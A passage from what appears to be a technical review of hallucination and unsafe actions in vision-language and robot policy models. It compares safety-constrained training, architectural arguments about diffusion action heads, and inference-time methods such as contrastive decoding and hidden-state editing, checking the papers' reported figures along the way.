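The total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%. Adding a fixed penalty to FLaRe's reward worked less well. In the hardest task, success fell to 45.0% and the cost was still 18.2. A robot trained in single rooms without special hazards also did worse, succeeding in only 64.5% of searches with a cost of 5.0.

SafeVLA measures unsafe actions, which only partly overlap with hallucinations. A collision is an action hallucination under Soh and Lim's definition. Another violation, hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, is close to acting as if the obstacle weren't there. But a robot that carefully puts the knives in a cupboard instead of the missing dishwasher commits no violation.

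The test most relevant to that kitchen used unfamiliar goals and instructions, and nearly every attempt failed. FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. The SafeVLA robot tended to explore cautiously and then mostly stop moving. This is a much safer way to fail, but the robot doesn't report what is wrong, and stopping doesn't prove that it detected the problem.

The limit applies to the average cost, so individual attempts can still be dangerous. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA for not enforcing the limit while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) still relies on training alone, but adds a second network that estimates whether the robot can stay safe from its current position. Training uses only the task reward if it can, and only the safety signal if it can't.

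ShieldVLA's success rate averaged 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's across five simulated settings. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the costs it lists imply a 55% reduction in total cost and an average reduction of about 47% across the five settings.

ShieldVLA counts an attempt as successful only if it has no violations. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation attempts, compared with 86.5% in its own paper. Many of the original successes probably included at least one unsafe event.

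Cost figures need to be reported with success rates, because a robot can reduce its cost by doing less, much as a model can lower its CHAIR score by describing less. VisionCBF, another method in the comparison, had a slightly lower navigation cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 against 1.44) but succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA. When Tayal and Nambi replaced ShieldVLA's graded safety scores with a simple collision signal, a robot arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate also fell, from 45% to 25%.

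The graded scores come from a vision-language model that answers questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. This model can hallucinate too, and Tayal and Nambi found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did a poor job of scoring rare situations. ShieldVLA's results are all from simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran their policy on a real robot, but they provide only videos of those runs and no success rate.

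### Forgetting what the model knew

Fine-tuning for one job can damage a model's other abilities. In the LangForce experiments, the ordinary model after robot training answered a mathematics problem with repetitive gibberish, while the LangForce model solved it. A plausible explanation is that when a policy can succeed without the instruction, nothing in training maintains its ability to process language.

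Another variant added a loss for predicting the instruction from the image. This model stayed fluent, but when asked about large language models, it replied with a command to pick up some broccoli. Its success rate on SimplerEnv was 56.9%, barely above the ordinary model's 55.2%. Training it to predict robot instructions evidently didn't preserve much general ability, and may even have strengthened the link between scene and task that creates the shortcut.

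This evidence consists of a few example conversations. LangForce may also lose some of its ability to discuss images. That loss matters more here because recognizing that a kitchen has no dishwasher is a visual skill. DPO and NVIDIA's reinforcement learning both limit how far the model drifts from an earlier copy. This probably reduces forgetting, but it mainly constrains outputs on the training prompts and can't guarantee that the model keeps unrelated skills.

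### The cost of training

A round of APASI takes about 520 minutes on eight V100 graphics processors, or roughly 69 processor-hours, and making the pairs takes nearly a third of that. LangForce processes each example in two orders, but the two can share the image computation, so training time increases only slightly.

Reinforcement learning generally needs more computation, because each update requires several new outputs and a reward for each. To reduce this, NVIDIA selected scenes where the model's preferences conflicted with the rewards and added a similar number of random scenes.

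SafeVLA trained for 15 million steps on each of the simpler tasks and 25 million on the hardest. At one step per second, 15 million steps would take one real robot about 174 days, and the robot would have to collide with things to learn to avoid them. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action and estimates the risk of a collision. This avoids real damage during training, but if the video model fails to predict a collision, the policy won't learn to avoid it.

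## Changing the model's architecture

Soh and Lim argue that some action hallucinations, meaning physically invalid actions, come from the model's architecture, so more data can't remove them completely. Their argument applies to action heads that turn random noise into movement, such as diffusion and flow-matching heads.

### Left or right of the island

Their example is a robot that has to get around a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can go left or right, but anything in between runs into the island. The argument has four premises:

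1. The noise is connected, so any noise value can change gradually into any other through values that could also occur. This is true of Gaussian noise, the usual choice.
2. The action head is continuous, so a small enough change in the noise makes only a small change in the action.
3. The safe actions form at least two separate groups, with forbidden actions between them.
4. In the same situation, the policy sometimes picks from one group and sometimes from another.

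Suppose one noise value sends the robot left of the island and another sends it right. As the first value gradually changes into the second, the robot's path must shift continuously from left to right, so at some point it crosses the island. Moving that path by a millimeter doesn't clear the island, so nearby noise values also give invalid paths. These values fill a small region, and a random draw has a nonzero chance of landing in it.

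That probability could still be tiny, so Soh and Lim also derive a lower bound:

H ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q

- H is the probability of an invalid action.
- pᵢ is the probability that the noise falls within a typical range and produces safe option i.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
- W is half the minimum gap between safe options. Everything within W of an option, but outside it, must be forbidden.
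- L is the generator's sensitivity to noise, the most that the action can change per unit of noise within the typical range.
- q is the probability that the noise falls outside that range.

Say the gap is 10 cm, so W is 5 cm, and one unit of noise can move the path by up to 50 cm. Then W/L = 0.1. If the robot uses both options equally often, each has probability p, and H = 1 − 2p. Ignoring the small term q:

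1 − 2p ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.1) − 2p

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.1) ≤ 0.5

p ≤ Φ(−0.1) ≈ 0.46

H ≥ 1 − 2Φ(−0.1) ≈ 0.08

At least 8% of the outputs are invalid, no matter how good the training data is. A generator ten times as sensitive to noise would lower the bound to 0.8%, because it crosses the gap faster. Using one option only 1% of the time would instead lower it to about 0.7%. But smooth generators, which are less sensitive, tend to train more stably and move more predictably.

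Soh and Lim checked this with small flow-matching and diffusion models. The actions were points on a plane, and the safe ones formed parallel strips with forbidden gaps between them. Every training example was safe, but the models still produced points in the gaps. The share of these invalid points tended to rise roughly in line with the number of strips, and it also rose with W/L.

### Tight tolerances

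Contact tasks cause a different problem, even when there is only one safe option. To grasp a mug from the side, a gripper can approach from any angle and at a range of heights, but its distance, tilt and direction must be almost exactly right. The valid actions lie within a small tolerance δ of a thin surface. If d numbers describe an action and only k of them can vary freely, then for small tolerances:

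success probability ≤ C × δ^(d−k) × highest probability density near the surface

C is a constant that depends on the surface. In Soh and Lim's simulated mug grasp, d = 7 and k = 2. Halving the tolerance divides δ⁵ by 32, so the generator may need to pack its outputs 32 times as densely to keep the same success rate.

To avoid hallucinating, a model that turns noise into actions must either fold, mapping many separate noise values to the same action, or collapse, squeezing a large region of noise into a small region of actions. Flow matching can't fold, at least in theory, because each of its steps is reversible, so it has to collapse.

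Several refinement steps make this easier. Ten steps that each halve distances shrink them about a thousandfold, though no single step is extreme. The minimum number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In the mug example, if no step shrinks any direction by more than half, a tenfold tighter tolerance adds (5 × ln 10)/(7 × ln 2) ≈ 2.4 steps to the minimum. In the simulation, invalid grasps became much more common as the tolerance tightened, and adding steps made each step less extreme.

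The best evidence from robot tasks comes from *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the same networks on 28 benchmarks to compare flow matching with plain regression, which predicts one action in one pass. Flow matching was clearly better on only a few, mostly those that need high precision. In Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, flow matching succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%.

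They then built a two-step policy, trained with noise added before the second step, that roughly matched the nine-step flow policy. Training with noise but no second step did no better than regression, and a second step without noise did worse.

These results support refinement but don't confirm the theorem. The two-step policy starts from a fixed value, so it always gives the same action for a given observation and has no spread of outputs to concentrate. Soh and Lim say their theory explains the findings, while Pan and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown.

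Refinement takes time, although often only the action head has to run again, so some developers are reducing the number of steps. The action head in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) learns the average velocity over a whole interval so that it can run just once. Such a head has to narrow its output to an acceptable action in one step, which may be harder to learn when tolerances are tight.

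### Do real policies meet the premises?

Most diffusion and flow-matching heads can fairly be described as continuous. Extra refinement steps don't change this, because a chain of continuous steps is continuous, though they can make the whole chain steeper. The argument doesn't cover heads that pick from a fixed set of tokens. The size of L matters more in practice, because the theorem is consistent with both an 8% bound and a one-in-a-billion bound. Soh and Lim estimated L only for their small simulated models.

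The proof generously assumes that the policy has perfect information about the physical state, so perceptual mistakes can't explain the invalid actions in it. A real robot will make those mistakes as well. Soh and Lim note that the argument also applies to a policy that has only its past observations and the instruction. In either case, the argument concerns how noise becomes movement, so it doesn't explain why a robot would treat a nonexistent dishwasher as real.

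The gap between safe options depends on how much movement the head generates at once. A meter from the island, a 1 cm step left, right or straight ahead is safe, so no gap separates the safe actions. A gap appears when the head generates a whole path, or when a safe step straight ahead leads to a dead end. Many systems generate a long movement but carry out only the beginning before generating another, so they can commit to one side later.

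The weakest premise is probably that the policy uses both options when two are equally good. Pan and colleagues looked for this where it seemed most likely, such as in a pushing task where going left or right around a block works equally well. All the sampled paths went to the same side.

They also replaced the policy's action with the average of 64 samples. If some samples had gone left around the block and others right, the average would have gone straight into it. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on the pushing task, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

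They attribute this to sparse demonstrations. Two operators rarely do different things in almost the same scene, so the policy learns to go left in one scene and right in another. When Pan and colleagues trained a flow policy on artificial data with two actions for the same observation, it learned both. They leave open how often this happens in models trained on many tasks.

### Ways around the gap

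A designer can break continuity by having the model make a discrete choice before it generates a continuous movement. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the language model could output "go left", and the action head would then generate only leftward paths. Soh and Lim cite Hybrid Diffusion Planner as suggestive evidence, since it generates a symbolic plan and a continuous trajectory together and performs better on long tasks. The discrete choice also moves the risk to the planner that makes it, which can choose left when the left side is blocked.

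Another option is to make the whole action discrete. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) divides each motor quantity into 512 bins and compares discrete heads with continuous ones. A discrete head that chose every bin independently in one pass succeeded on 27.1% of simulated RoboCasa attempts, while continuous regression succeeded on 38.8%.

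Making the choices independently seems to have caused the problem. If forward-left and backward-right are both valid, choosing each direction separately can also produce forward-right, which may not be valid. The robot can also start a movement to the left and finish it to the right. So discrete output can bring back a similar error.

Refining the bins over several steps greatly reduced these mixtures, and success reached 53.9%, slightly above the 52.7% for continuous flow matching. This is evidence against the common view that robots need continuous output for precision, but refining the bins takes the same repeated computation as continuous refinement. *VQActFlow* (2026) keeps the movement continuous but steers it at each step with a prediction over discrete categories, instead of committing to one option in a single prediction.

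A mixture of experts divides the options among several smaller networks. *VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a random code to choose one expert, which alone generates the movement. Because the system switches between experts, it can jump from left to right. Blending their movements would make the system's output continuous again.

They compared this with a one-step flow policy and a ten-step diffusion policy on an obstacle course with several valid routes. The times below are averages over three sets of simulated tasks.

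| Policy | Simulated obstacle course | Real obstacle course | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step flow | 2% | 0/10 | 17.7 ms |
| Mixture of experts, one step | 91% | 8/10 | 18.7 ms |
| Diffusion, ten steps | 89% | 6/10 | 87.7 ms |

The one-step flow policy often averaged the routes and drove into an obstacle. But the diffusion policy is also continuous, and it did almost as well as the mixture in simulation, so the topological argument can't explain most of the one-step policy's failures. A better explanation is that a single step has to predict the average of all the routes, while a policy with more steps can then move toward one of them. The clear benefit of the experts is speed, since they get a similar result in about a fifth of the diffusion policy's time.

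The designer also has to choose the number of experts. Zhai and colleagues found that using too many made training unstable and lowered performance. An expert may also learn more than one option.

Projection moves an invalid action to a feasible one, for example with a low-level controller or touch sensors. A designer can also describe actions in coordinates that allow only feasible movements. Soh and Lim propose both for contact tasks but test neither. Projection could help with the island too, because the nearest free path switches abruptly from left to right. But projection requires an accurate model of what is feasible, and the nearest feasible action may be useless for the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that generative action heads don't guarantee feasibility by themselves.

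The simplest remedy is to allow the policy only one action for each observation. When Pan and colleagues did this by fixing the noise at zero, success stayed at 97% on the pushing task and 99% on the kitchen task, and fell from 80% to 78% on Tool-Hang.

Yi and colleagues found something similar with guidance, a sampling method that sharpens the model's probabilities. Guidance made the one-pass discrete head's actions much less varied but raised its RoboCasa success rate from 27.1% to 49.2%. Less varied actions can still succeed because a task usually requires only one good route.

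The robot loses its alternative routes, which matters if the route it kept is blocked and it can't generate another. Keeping the noise fixed also doesn't remove the gap entirely. If the policy goes left from one starting position and right from another, and its action changes continuously with position, it will head for the island from some position between the two, though the robot may never be in that position.

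### Architecture and hallucination in descriptions

None of this addresses how the rest of the network affects what a model reports seeing. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the language model, the visual representation, and the alignment between them.

An image generator edited photographs, for instance by adding or removing an object, and 502 edited images remained after manual checks. Each yes/no question is asked about an original image and an edited one, and the correct answer differs between the two. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Some pairs test for co-occurrence errors, such as reporting an object because it usually appears with the others, and some test for similarity errors, where the model confuses objects that look alike.

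Another 100 questions have no answer in the image, such as the name of a car's owner. Six language models rated how uncertain each reply sounded, giving a total score out of 100 (higher is better). The other columns show the percentage of pairs answered correctly.

| Change | Co-occurrence | Similarity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters | 61.0 → 62.4 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 56.6 → 60.0 |
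| BLIP-2, larger language model | 30.9 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 31.0 | 4.7 → 9.0 |
| InstructBLIP, larger language model | 9.2 → 24.0 | 27.5 → 39.1 | 8.2 → 11.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, different language model of the same size | 61.0 → 62.6 | 71.8 → 72.2 | 56.6 → 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, higher-resolution encoder | 33.7 → 34.9 | 44.6 → 47.7 | 12.4 → 11.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, training all parameters instead of a small added set | 22.2 → 28.9 | 34.2 → 35.6 | 14.8 → 15.6 |
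| LLaVA-1.5 7B to LLaVA-1.6 7B | 34.9 → 61.0 | 47.7 → 71.8 | 11.8 → 56.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that a larger language model helps only a little, mostly with co-occurrence errors, and that a better visual encoder mainly reduces similarity errors. The table only loosely supports this. The larger language model helped InstructBLIP a lot but made BLIP-2 worse at telling similar objects apart. LLaVA-1.5 also scored lower on both kinds of pair with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

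Many of the differences are also small. The percentages imply that there were about 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs. The gain from the larger language model in LLaVA-1.6 and the similarity gain from the sharper encoder in LLaVA-1.5 are therefore only about five pairs each. The encoder result is somewhat more believable because LLaVA-1.3 shows a similar gain.

LLaVA-1.6 showed by far the largest improvement, but it has both higher-resolution input and better instruction data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. The alignment results don't isolate the effect of architecture either, because they mostly compare amounts of training. The paper is also inconsistent about alignment, which reduces uncertainty errors according to the abstract but co-occurrence errors according to the conclusion.

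A model's uncertainty score rises when its answers express doubt, whether or not it expresses doubt in the right cases. MiniGPT-4 scored 45.2 and GPT-5 scored 38.6, although GPT-5 answered 72.7% of the yes/no pairs correctly and MiniGPT-4 answered 26.4% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. The six models used as judges were also among those compared.

The encoder result may matter most for robots, because mistaking a steel-fronted cupboard for a dishwasher is a similarity error. But the models were tested only on answering questions, and even with the sharper encoder, LLaVA-1.5 was wrong on at least one image in more than half of the similarity pairs.

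## Changing how outputs are generated at inference

A designer who cannot retrain a model can still change how it produces its output. One family of methods adjusts the scores from which the model picks each token, or the movement that a robot policy proposes. Another edits the network's internal vectors while it runs. Both leave the trained weights unchanged, but most versions need access to the token scores or internal vectors, and a company that uses a model through an API often has access to neither.

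### Subtracting the scores for a distorted image

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a method from 2024, runs the model twice for each token, once on the real image and once on a noisy copy. If a word scores just as well on the noisy copy, its score probably comes from language habits and not from the picture. VCD therefore subtracts one set of scores from the other:

contrastive score = (1 + α) × logit on the true image − α × logit on the distorted image

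A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives the ordinary model. Suppose someone asks whether the kitchen contains a dishwasher, with α = 1 and these invented scores:

| Answer | True image | Distorted image | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 |
| No | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 |

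VCD changes the more likely answer from "yes", at about 55%, to "no", at about 62%. The noise lowers the score for "no" by 0.8 but barely lowers the score for "yes", so little of the "yes" score came from the image.

Subtraction can also promote nonsense. If the word "purple" scores −3 on the true image and −9 on the distorted one, its contrastive score is 2 × (−3) + 9 = 3, which beats both sensible answers. VCD prevents this with a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if:

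p(token | true image) ≥ β × p(most likely token | true image)

With β = 0.1 and a top probability of 0.55, the cut-off removes every token below 0.055, including "purple".

### Why a better score may not mean fewer hallucinations

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that VCD and similar methods don't reduce hallucination. They attribute the methods' gains on POPE, the test with yes/no questions about objects, to two side effects.

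One is a shift toward "yes". Yin and colleagues found that, unlike in the dishwasher example, distorting an image usually makes the model answer "no" more often, because objects are hard to find in a noisy picture. On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the real images and 28.2% with the distorted ones.

Let d be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" on the true image, and d′ the same difference on the distorted image. VCD changes the difference to:

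d + α × (d − d′)

If distortion shifts the model toward "no", d′ is smaller than d and the result moves toward "yes". For example, with d = −0.2, d′ = −0.9 and α = 1, the new difference is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so this shift helps a model that answers "no" too often and hurts one that answers "yes" too often. The table shows both cases for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The adversarial questions are about absent objects that a model is especially likely to hallucinate.

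| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photos, random objects | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| COCO photos, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA photos, adversarial objects | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA photos, adversarial objects | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

These figures also reveal how often the model claimed to see something absent. On a balanced test with only yes/no answers, the share of absent objects that the model reports as present is:

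0.5 + share of "yes" answers − accuracy

For the COCO questions, this gives about 2% with ordinary decoding and 8% with VCD, so VCD made the model hallucinate almost four times as often. Accuracy on this hallucination test still rose, because the share of present objects that the model missed fell from about 24% to 15%.

Yin and colleagues built two sham methods to see how little the gain needs to involve the image. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The table shows accuracy in percent on COCO photos, averaged over three models. Popular objects are those common in the dataset.

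| Objects | Ordinary | VCD | Sham prompt | Sham rule for close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.6 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Adversarial | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The rule for close calls beat VCD for every model on every set of objects.

The other side effect comes from the cut-off. Many papers test VCD with sampling, where the system picks a token at random according to the probabilities. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a cell phone that wasn't there and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 9.12%, so the cut-off removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. This has the same effect as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and it doesn't depend on the distorted image.

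Yin and colleagues tested the cut-off alone on GQA photos. It raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points over plain sampling, while full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. On average, the cut-off accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain, though they say it accounts for nearly all of it. Full VCD beat the cut-off alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The rest of the gain could come from the shift toward "yes" or from some real benefit.

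The caption results are stronger evidence, because captions have no yes/no balance to correct. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the CHAIR score, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, from 7.2% to 8.1%. With sampling, VCD raised it from 7.7% to 8.3%, while the cut-off alone lowered it to 7.4%.

Together with the caption results, the sham's matching gains make a strong case against VCD on these models, all of which are now old, though they don't prove that VCD works the same way as the sham. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit. With VCD, 20.3% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 20.4% for greedy decoding. MiniGPT-4 improved more, from 32.4% with greedy decoding to 29.0% with VCD. It is less clear whether all contrastive decoding fails, because newer methods subtract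 something other than noise.

### Subtracting similar images and altered scenes

Sometimes the image itself misleads the model, and adding noise to the image can't reveal this. *Retrieve-then-compare mitigates visual hallucination in multi-modal large language models* (2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 wrote "green" where "gray" was right. The image added 5.0 to the score for "gray", but also 3.9 for "green" and 4.3 for "brown", so VCD would raise all three scores.

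The paper's retrieval contrastive decoding (RCD) instead looks up similar photos and subtracts the scores they produce, along with those from a noisy image. When similar photos replaced the original, the score for "gray" fell from 13.3 to 7.9 on average, while the score for "green" changed relatively little, so the subtraction penalizes "green" more. LLaVA-Next answered 100 questions 20 times each and gave at least one wrong answer to about 75% of them. In about 69% of those cases, it gave the same wrong answer for a similar photo.

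The team also tested RCD on 200 questions about traffic scenes. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 27.1% for LLaVA-Next, from 23.2% to 24.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 21.3% to 21.5% for InstructBLIP. The comparison used greedy decoding, so the cut-off can't explain the gains, but the largest gain, 2.4 points, is only about five questions. About one in eight questions concerned which maneuver a driver should make, and no car acted on the answers, so the test measures scene understanding and provides little evidence about driving decisions.

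The same experiments fit Yin and colleagues' account of VCD fairly well. On POPE, VCD raised LLaVA-Next's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.6 points. It made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO photos and lowered it by more than 2 points on each of the other two sets.

*3D-VCD* (Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou, 2026) applies contrastive decoding in a setting closer to robotics, where the model reads a list of the objects in a room with the category, position and size of each. The method distorts this list by changing some of the categories, such as table to desk, and adding random errors to the positions and sizes. It then combines the scores from the original and distorted lists using the VCD formula with α = 1.

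The main test, 3D-POPE, consists of questions about whether a room contains a given object. The base model, 3D-LLM, answered "yes" almost every time and so scored about 50%. In the table, the share of absent objects that the model rejected is calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Absent objects | Accuracy, 3D-LLM | Accuracy, 3D-VCD | Absent objects rejected, 3D-VCD | Present objects confirmed, 3D-VCD |
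|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.1% | 68.0% | 43% | 93% |
| Popular | 49.9% | 54.0% | 15% | 93% |
| Adversarial | 49.9% | 54.9% | 17% | 93% |

Here the contrast shifts answers toward "no", the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. The model rejected only about 7% of the objects that were present, so it wasn't answering "no" indiscriminately. But it still claimed to find more than 80% of the absent objects in the two harder sets, so a robot could not rely on the contrast to notice a missing dishwasher.

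Ogunleye and colleagues also applied the method to the HEAL prompts that mention an absent object, where the output is a set of formal goals for a plan. The results were mixed:

| Model | Absent objects, before → after | Invalid states, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 4.13% → 3.55% | 16.45% → 5.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.58% → 2.39% | 9.49% → 12.43% |

The paper describes this as a substantial reduction in both kinds of hallucination across models, but Llama's invalid states increased. For HEAL, the method leaves the scene unchanged and contrasts two versions of the instruction, one with the absent object and one without it. In practice, a robot in a kitchen receives only one version. To create the other, it would have to identify which words to remove, which would already solve the problem.

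### Strengthening the instruction

A robot policy that takes the visual shortcut ignores its instruction, so removing the instruction is more informative than distorting the image. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, propose Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). It computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

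a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1 + α, this is the VCD formula applied to movements. Suppose an arm with no instruction would move 4 cm to the left, toward the Coke can it usually picks up. Told to pick up the Sprite on the right, it moves only 1 cm to the left. With ω = 1.5:

a = −4 + 1.5 × (−1 + 4) = 0.5 cm to the right

With ω = 3, the arm would move 5 cm to the right and might overshoot the can. Fang and colleagues also found this tradeoff in practice. Stronger guidance weakens the shortcut, but too much makes the movements inaccurate. They set ω to 1.5 for most policies and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most on the image. The formula is a heuristic and does not guarantee that the exaggerated movement is physically possible.

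One version runs the same policy a second time with the instruction removed. The other trains a separate model on demonstrations without instructions, so it isn't entirely training-free.

To test them, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which pairs scenes from the LIBERO benchmark with 50 new tasks that the robot could carry out. Each policy made 50 attempts per task. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on the instructed task and on the old training task, which the robot should not have performed.

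| Policy | Instructed task: no guidance | Same policy | Separate model | Old task: no guidance | Same policy | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 31.1 |

Guidance is much better at stopping the old task than at completing the instructed one. With a separate model, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the old task fell by almost 38 points, but its success on the instructed task rose by less than 2 points. Limited skill is part of the problem. With the separate model, π0.5 touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%, but finished the task in fewer than half of those. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

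The results on a real arm were better. The paper reports average improvements of 9.4 percentage points in grounding (whether the robot went for the right object or goal) and 17.2 in success. Across 18 tasks with ten attempts each, grounding rose from 139 to 156 of 180 attempts and success from 94 to 125. Nearly all the extra successes came from the 12 tasks with at most one demonstration, where success rose from 46 to 73 of 120. On the six well-practiced tasks, it rose from 48 to 52 of 60.

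Guidance did not always overcome the habit. When told to pick up the left of three identical cups, π0.5 took the middle one, as it had in training, in 8 of 10 attempts without guidance and 7 of 10 with it. Guidance helped more in another test, where the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot put both on the tray in 8 of 10 attempts without guidance and 3 of 10 with it.

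More demonstrations are a serious alternative. On four of the unfamiliar tasks, Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations per task:

| Demonstrations of each new task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

A second demonstration helped about as much as guidance did, and using both worked best. When the designer can anticipate a task, recording a second demonstration may be simpler than running two policies. Guidance is more useful for requests that nobody anticipated.

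All of these instructions were feasible. If the kitchen had no dishwasher, CAG would exaggerate the arm's response to an instruction it couldn't carry out, and the formula cannot produce a refusal.

### Editing hidden states

The last group of methods changes the hidden state, the vector that each layer of the network passes to the next. Dastmalchi and colleagues' method, CIPHER, looks for directions in these vectors that correspond to hallucination and removes them. The preparation happens once:

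1. GPT-3.5 adds a plausible but absent object to the captions of 5,000 photos.
2. An image generator partly covers each photo with noise and reconstructs it to match the false caption. Five versions of each give 25,000 edited images.
3. The vision-language model processes the original, true caption twice, once with the real photo and once with the edited ones.
4. For each layer, CIPHER averages the hidden states over the words of the caption and subtracts the average for the real photo from the average for the edited ones.
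5. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, extracts the directions that account for most of these differences. For LLaVA-1.5, CIPHER keeps eight per layer.

During generation, CIPHER removes the part of the hidden state h that lies along each direction vⱼ:

h_clean = h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ

For example, if h = (3, 4) and the only direction is v = (1, 0), then h · v = 3 and the result is (0, 4). CIPHER does this for every new token in the upper half of the network.

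The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 20.4% to 13.1% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 18.5% for MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 13.6% for mPLUG-Owl2. A judge model also rated the descriptions as more detailed, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from leaving out detail. For LLaVA-1.5, using false captions instead of edited images to find the directions reduced the share only to 15.2%.

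The photos used to find the directions and those used to test them both came from COCO, so the directions may work less well on images from a robot's camera. They could also partly reflect traces that the image generator left. CIPHER's effect on decisions is unknown because the tests involved only descriptions and questions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, edit the hidden states of robot policies, but they don't search for a hallucination direction. They began by covering the target object with the image's average color and measuring how much each layer's hidden state changed:

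object awareness = ‖h_masked − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

In π0.5, this measure rose through the early and middle layers but fell in the late ones. The object seems to have less influence just before the policy produces an action. To counter this, STAR carries information forward from earlier layers. Each layer k normally adds an update Δhₖ to the hidden state, and in the last third of the layers STAR adds a running average instead:

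mₖ = β × mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) × Δhₖ

STAR sets β between 0.25 and 0.55 at each control step, based on the robot's recent motion. It uses a higher β when the arm moves steadily in a straight line and a lower β when the arm rotates or changes speed abruptly. A lower β keeps the policy closer to its normal behavior.

| Policy | Simulated test | Success without STAR | Success with STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5 | SimplerEnv | 41.0% | 46.3% |
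| OpenVLA | SimplerEnv | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | LIBERO-PRO | 40.3% | 43.2% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-PRO | 48.2% | 50.1% |

The average gain is 4.0 points. For π0.5, almost all of it came from tasks with a changed goal or target object, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly in three of the other four task groups. A real robot arm put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts, up from 17, but the difference could easily be chance.

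STAR's gains also depend heavily on its settings. It uses four measurements of the robot's motion, and dropping any one of them lowered OpenVLA's success to between 30.1% and 31.7%, about the same as without STAR. Other ranges for β gave success rates between 28.9% and 34.1%. If the team chose the settings on this benchmark, the gain could shrink on new tasks. The awareness measure shows that covering an object changes the hidden state, but not that the policy uses the object correctly.

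### Delay and memory

*ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the second pass through the model that VCD needs. Attention heads determine which parts of the input each token draws on. In one layer, ONLY keeps the heads whose attention is relatively more spread out over the text than over the image, and switches off the rest. This gives a second prediction that leans more on language. If the two predictions differ enough, ONLY subtracts the second from the first, much as VCD does, and if they nearly agree, it adds them.

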